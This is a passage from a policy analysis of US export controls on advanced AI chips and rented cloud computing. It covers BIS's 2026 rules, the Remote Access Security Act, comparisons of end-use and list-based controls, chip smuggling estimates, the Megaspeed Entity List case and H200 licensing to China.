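The change makes the rule much easier to apply, because a provider can look up a parent company and count its own chips but can seldom find out whether a model will end up in a weapons laboratory. However, the rule also covers a lot of harmless work, like the medical model in Osaka. BIS justifies the rule on the grounds that computing on this scale can train and run models that could support military and intelligence activities. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, "algorithmic theft" and disinformation, only some of which are covered by ordinary catch-all controls.

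The third situation in the May 2025 statement has no obvious counterpart in section 744.24. An American engineer who helps a data center full of Huawei chips train a model for a Chinese company is not exporting or transferring a covered chip. Unless the chips are subject to the EAR, only the U.S.-person controls are likely to apply, and for ordinary AI training those controls still apply only when there is a weapons or military-intelligence use.

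The AI Diffusion Rule, formally BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), had instead tried to control the model weights that the computing produced. Its entry 4E091 applied to the weights of unpublished models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule also covered cloud providers indirectly, through a red flag for those that helped train such a model for companies headquartered in certain countries, because the provider might hand over controlled weights when the training was finished.

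The two rules have very different thresholds. A customer with 759 H100s, just under the limit in section 744.24, could perform about 10^25 operations in a year if the chips ran at 40 percent of their rated speed. At that rate, it would need about ten years to train a model that met the 4E091 threshold. The newer rule therefore applies to much smaller projects, but only when the customer is Chinese-owned or has a similar connection to another D:5 country or Macau.

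BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule removed 4E091 from the control list, so the EAR no longer have a list-based control written specifically for model weights. For most unpublished weights, BIS is left with its power to issue notices and the end-use and end-user controls that Wolf and Weinstein described in 2023.

### BIS's authority and the computing already rented

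The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives BIS power over exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items, and over some activities of U.S. persons, but it does not mention remote access. BIS therefore wrote section 744.24 to require a license for the chips rather than for renting access to them. Wiley concludes that the rule "materially narrows" BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it.

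BIS has a strong case when someone exports a new chip, because an agency that can forbid a sale for one use can presumably forbid it for another. Its case is weaker for a chip that has been in Osaka since 2025. BIS has to argue that renting the chip to someone new is a "transfer", even if the owner keeps it in the same rack. The EAR supports this argument because it defines an in-country transfer to include a change of end use. BIS's own advisory opinions weaken the argument, since a data center could have read them as permission to choose its customers freely. Chips in US data centers appear to be outside the rule altogether, because nobody exports them or transfers them within a foreign country.

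The legality of earlier remote access is also disputed. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS makes "significant but contestable" assertions in the rule about the legal status of earlier data center projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Wiley says US export controls did not previously bar data centers from providing such access. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had been exploiting "for years". If it was a loophole, the companies that used it were mostly acting lawfully. The older rules could already have applied where a provider knew of a military-intelligence use, and providers had fair warning of that from the May 2025 statement. For ordinary commercial rentals before November 2026, the providers seem to have the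 better argument.

Congress could settle much of this with the Remote Access Security Act. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, by 369 votes to 22, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*. The bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Remote Access Security Act*) would add "remote access" to the transactions that BIS may control. It defines remote access as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from another location, where the Commerce Secretary determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The item could be anywhere, so BIS could control foreign persons' access to chips inside the United States.

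The House text applies to any item under US export jurisdiction, including software. IAPS thinks it would probably also give BIS authority over access to AI models, which was in doubt in Commerce's June 2026 letter to Anthropic. The Senate version, which Senator Dave McCormick introduced in December 2025, is narrower. It covers only items on the Commerce Control List, only users connected with China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, and only infrastructure as a service. IAPS objects that a Chinese company could avoid it by training on a managed platform, where the provider supplies the training software as well as the machines. It recommends extending the bill to those services.

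Neither version had become law by early December 2026, but Congress was close to passing some form of the idea. Faisal (2026) reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, and that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had given the last necessary approval on December 3. One of the three bills, the AI Overwatch Act, includes language backed by McCormick on Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centers.

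## Whether end-use rules work better than lists and country-wide restrictions

Wolf's *Reviewing the Bureau of Industry and Security, Part I* (2023), his testimony to a House subcommittee, contains two tests useful for comparing kinds of control. A control is effective if it stops the users of concern from getting the item from any source, or makes it harder for them to do so. It is counterproductive if foreign competitors earn the revenue that US companies give up and use it to overtake them.

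A ban on selling American pumps to a missile factory fails the first test if the factory can buy equally good pumps from Germany. It fails the second if the German company uses the profit to develop a better pump. Wolf thought passing both tests depended mainly on whether allies adopted similar controls and whether Congress gave BIS far more money. He did not apply the tests to human-rights controls or to purpose-built military items, which he thought needed different standards.

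### The advantages of controlling the use

End-use and end-user rules do best on the second test, how much business they shift to foreign rivals. A US computer maker that is barred from supplying a missile program can still sell to airlines and hospitals in the same country, so a foreign rival gains only the missile program's orders. If BIS restricted the computers themselves, some of the airlines and hospitals would also switch to foreign suppliers.

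End-use rules also cover products too ordinary to put on a list. In his *Testimony before the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2024), Wolf applied this argument to mass surveillance, which relies mostly on widely available commercial products. He thought allied governments could affect it only by controlling uses, users and services as well as listed items.

End-use rules do not need technical thresholds, which can go out of date and which companies can design chips to stay under. The chips Nvidia sold to China under the October 2022 limits offered what BIS called "nearly comparable AI model training capability", and BIS tightened the limits after a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model on H800s, which were among these chips, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025). But an end-use rule limited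 to weapons would not have stopped DeepSeek either, because training a commercial model is not a weapons use.

### Civilian buyers in China

For years the United States blocked chip sales to customers openly affiliated with the Chinese military but let commercial companies in China buy the same chips. Allen and Goldston conclude that this mostly failed to stop shell companies from buying chips for the military. The October 2022 controls applied to all of China, so exporters of the restricted chips no longer had to work out which Chinese buyers were genuinely commercial.

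Sales to genuine civilian buyers can also end up helping China's military. Under its military-civil fusion policy, the Chinese government tries to remove barriers between civilian industry and the armed forces, and BIS cited this policy when it introduced the 2022 controls. An AI company might buy chips for a shopping assistant, tell the seller the truth, and give the army a model two years later. A rule that depended on the seller's knowledge would not have required a license for the sale.

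This argument could justify restricting almost anything a modern economy uses. A country-wide restriction also costs exporters civilian sales and gives Chinese customers a reason to pay for domestic alternatives. Some people Wolf met abroad told him that US policy had already sped up China's development of the restricted technologies. BIS could license the harmless sales, but its officials would then have the same trouble as exporters in telling which sales are harmless.

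Which kind of control works better depends largely on its purpose. Wolf described the policy since 2022 as an effort to stop or delay China's development of advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and supercomputers, because the Biden administration considered these capabilities a threat in themselves. An end-use rule limited to weapons cannot achieve that, however well BIS enforces it. A country-wide chip ban is not enough to keep American help from a known missile program, since the program also needs pumps and engineers and may be in another country. The two kinds of control therefore do not seem to be substitutes.

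### What exporters can judge

Exporters are poorly placed to judge how a customer will use a general-purpose product. A company that sells a server may see little more than an order form, whereas one that installs a chemical reactor will see the plant around it. A notice from BIS helps only if BIS has good intelligence about the buyer.

Vague duties can do harm even when they block no sales. In 2023 Wolf warned that foreign customers who cannot predict US controls will remove harmless American parts from their products to protect their supply chains. Fear of large penalties may also lead firms to refuse lawful sales. Also in 2023, BIS imposed its largest stand-alone administrative penalty, $300 million, on a US company and a foreign affiliate over shipments of foreign-made items to Huawei, the Chinese electronics company.

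BIS could reduce the burden by naming more users, since an exporter can check a name in minutes. But list-based and country-wide controls can also be complex. Wolf said in 2024 that the latest rules were among the most complex export control regulations ever published, and that funding for BIS's training and outreach to exporters had not kept up.

### Controls that allies do not match

Wolf testified in 2024 that the newer end-use, end-user and US-person controls on China's chip industry had been disruptive but were "quickly becoming ineffective" because no other country had adopted any of them. He expected more from the list-based controls on chipmaking machines that Japan and the Netherlands had also imposed.

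Many allies lack the legal power to copy the US rules. Allen and Goldston compared US powers with those of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan as of March 2025:

| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| List-based | Can add items that no international agreement covers, and can target one country | Generally can add such items, but rarely for one country |
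| End-user | Entity List, for a broad range of security and foreign policy reasons | Only sanctions in the EU; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
| End-use | Weapons, military uses and advanced chipmaking | Weapons of mass destruction and some military uses, with a possible EU exception for surveillance |
| Services by citizens and companies | Includes support for advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction only |

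The older catch-alls do fairly well in this comparison. A German company that knowingly supplies a foreign missile program faces a rule much like the American one, so the program cannot simply switch suppliers. But an American company may need a license to service machines at an advanced chip factory in China, while a Japanese competitor may be free to do the work. The factory then keeps running and the Japanese company gets the contract, so the US control fails both of Wolf's tests.

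The United States can partly make up for this by claiming jurisdiction over foreign products. Under the foreign direct product rule, the EAR can apply to items that foreign companies make with US technology, software or equipment, and practically all chips are made this way. Wolf thought the approach worked well in the short term but expected manufacturers to replace American tools eventually.

Allies may also be unwilling to use the powers they have. Wolf found that most people he met at conferences abroad did not accept the security case for the China controls. He quoted one comment: "North Korea is a threat. China is a market." Japan and the Netherlands relied on existing law for their 2023 controls, but announced their plans months before the controls took effect. China's imports of chipmaking equipment rose to $5 billion in June and July 2023, from $2.9 billion in the same months of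 2022.

### How many restricted chips reach China anyway

Researchers can only estimate how many chips smugglers take to China. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) reports that Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist used public reports and a probabilistic model to estimate the number for 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand. They also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The advertised stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the CNAS paper calls this data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and two may advertise the same chips.

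A later estimate, in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), is higher. The cases it draws from indictments and investigative reporting add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Its median estimate, which allows for undetected smuggling, is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total AI computing power. The bottom of the range is close to the total from known cases, so most of the uncertainty is about how much smuggling has gone undetected.

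Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smugglers have more reason to hide shipments from Malaysian officials than from Chinese ones. But trading partners' figures often differ for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, so this evidence is indirect.

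These chips were on the control list, and sending them to China required a license. Smuggling on this scale is therefore evidence against list-based and country-wide controls as well as end-use rules. Without the controls, though, Chinese companies could have bought the chips openly, and probably in much larger numbers, so the smuggling does not show that the controls had no effect.

### Megaspeed and the limits of enforcement

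Megaspeed is a Singapore cloud company that grew out of a Chinese gaming business. Its affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). US officials began investigating in 2024 whether the company had diverted chips to China. They requested sales records from Nvidia in May 2025, and they and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed in June, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026). Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list that month. BIS did not add Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List until November 23, 2026.

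The allegation remains unproven. BIS based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say diversion had occurred, as Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out. Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to count its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November, but investigations were continuing, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

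The Megaspeed case points to a weakness in ownership tests as well as in end-use rules. Before November 2026, a seller generally needed no license to send advanced chips to Singapore or Malaysia unless the buyer had a parent in a D:5 country or Macau, or the seller knew of a prohibited use or destination. Megaspeed belonged to a holding company, Swiftdata, and the same Singaporean was the only director of both, so a seller who checked the company's records might not have found a reason to stop the sale.

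The Entity List restrictions cover everything subject to the EAR, including unlisted spare parts, and BIS will presumptively deny license applications. But the restrictions came more than a year after Nvidia's own decision and cannot undo earlier deliveries.

Inspections have limits too. In testimony to the House science committee, Allen described a December 2024 investigation by The Information, a technology news outlet, into how smugglers prepare for them. Some copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines for inspectors to find, so counting the servers would not have revealed the deception.

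BIS was short of staff and money even before the newest rules. Wolf testified in 2023 that it was handling well over 40,000 license applications and other requests a year, and that its licensing system was beyond full capacity. The proposed 2024 budget kept spending on export control policy and enforcement flat by his count, which excluded basic operations and a separate technology program. He also said BIS lacked the resources to properly evaluate whether any of its controls worked. The shortage probably affects end-use rules most, because finding out what a buyer does takes more work than checking a chip's specifications.

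### The suspended Affiliates Rule

A company on the Entity List can try to keep buying through a subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to companies at least 50 percent owned by listed companies. Exporters may have to trace ownership through several countries to apply the rule, and a listed company could avoid it by cutting its stake to 49 percent.

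The Bureau of Industry and Security suspended the rule in November 2025. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continued it through January 10, 2027.

The notice gives no policy reason, but DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) linked the extension to the US-China trade truce. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reported that on November 9 China extended the suspension of its own controls on those entities for two months to carry out the results of trade talks. Wolf had been telling skeptical foreigners that the US controls were about national security and not bargaining leverage, which is harder to argue when the two governments suspend controls in parallel.

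The suspension also means BIS has to name subsidiaries one at a time, as it did with Megaspeed's in Malaysia and Thailand. If Megaspeed set up another subsidiary in December 2026, the restrictions would not automatically cover it, although its connection to Megaspeed would be a red flag.

### Case-by-case sales of the H200

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) relaxed its country-wide restriction on chips for China and relied more on checks of the buyer and the use. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports from the United States to China and Macau. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800, but the newer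 B200 does not.

To get this review, the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay orders from US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment. The exporter may send China and Macau no more than half the computing power it has shipped to US customers in the same product. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, for example, it could send up to 500,000 to China. That is not far below Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025.

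The exporter must also confirm that the chips are not for weapons, military or military-intelligence uses, and give BIS a list of intended remote users connected with China, Russia, Iran and five other places. These requirements give BIS much more information than an ordinary catch-all rule, under which a seller who sees no red flag may have nothing to report. But the exporter still relies heavily on what the Chinese buyer says. In 2024 Wolf recommended a study of how China's intelligence, data and counter-sanctions laws affect the reliability of audits.

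The policy gives more weight to Wolf's second test than to his first. Nvidia can earn money that might otherwise go to a Chinese competitor, but Chinese companies get chips that the earlier policy would have denied them. The policy also treats Chinese companies at home better than their foreign subsidiaries. A company in Shanghai could get case-by-case review for H200s under the January rule, while its subsidiary in Singapore still faced a presumption of denial.

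### Licenses for five more countries

The November 2026 rule on rented computing also added a destination control. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which BIS says present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

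Section 744.24 depends on what the exporter knows about a data center's customers, so a buyer who lies convincingly may avoid it. The destination control applies whatever the seller knows, which lets officials examine a sale before the chips leave. If it had existed in 2023, it would have covered Megaspeed's purchases in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand even if the company had no Chinese parent. But a Brazilian university now needs a license for the same chips, even if nobody suspects the university of wrongdoing.

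According to Morrison Foerster, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the license requirement, provided that the exporter, reexporter or transferor meets reporting requirements. An American cloud company can equip a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for one. BIS may reasonably consider the American company easier to supervise. But the exemption also gives US firms a commercial advantage, and Wolf had warned that no ally would join a control just to help American industry.

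Smugglers may respond by routing shipments through countries where exporters still need no license. BIS has threatened import restrictions, new license requirements and other measures against governments that tolerate evasion. If BIS keeps adding countries to the license requirement, smugglers will find it harder to find a new route, but more sales to ordinary buyers will need licenses and BIS will have more applications to review.
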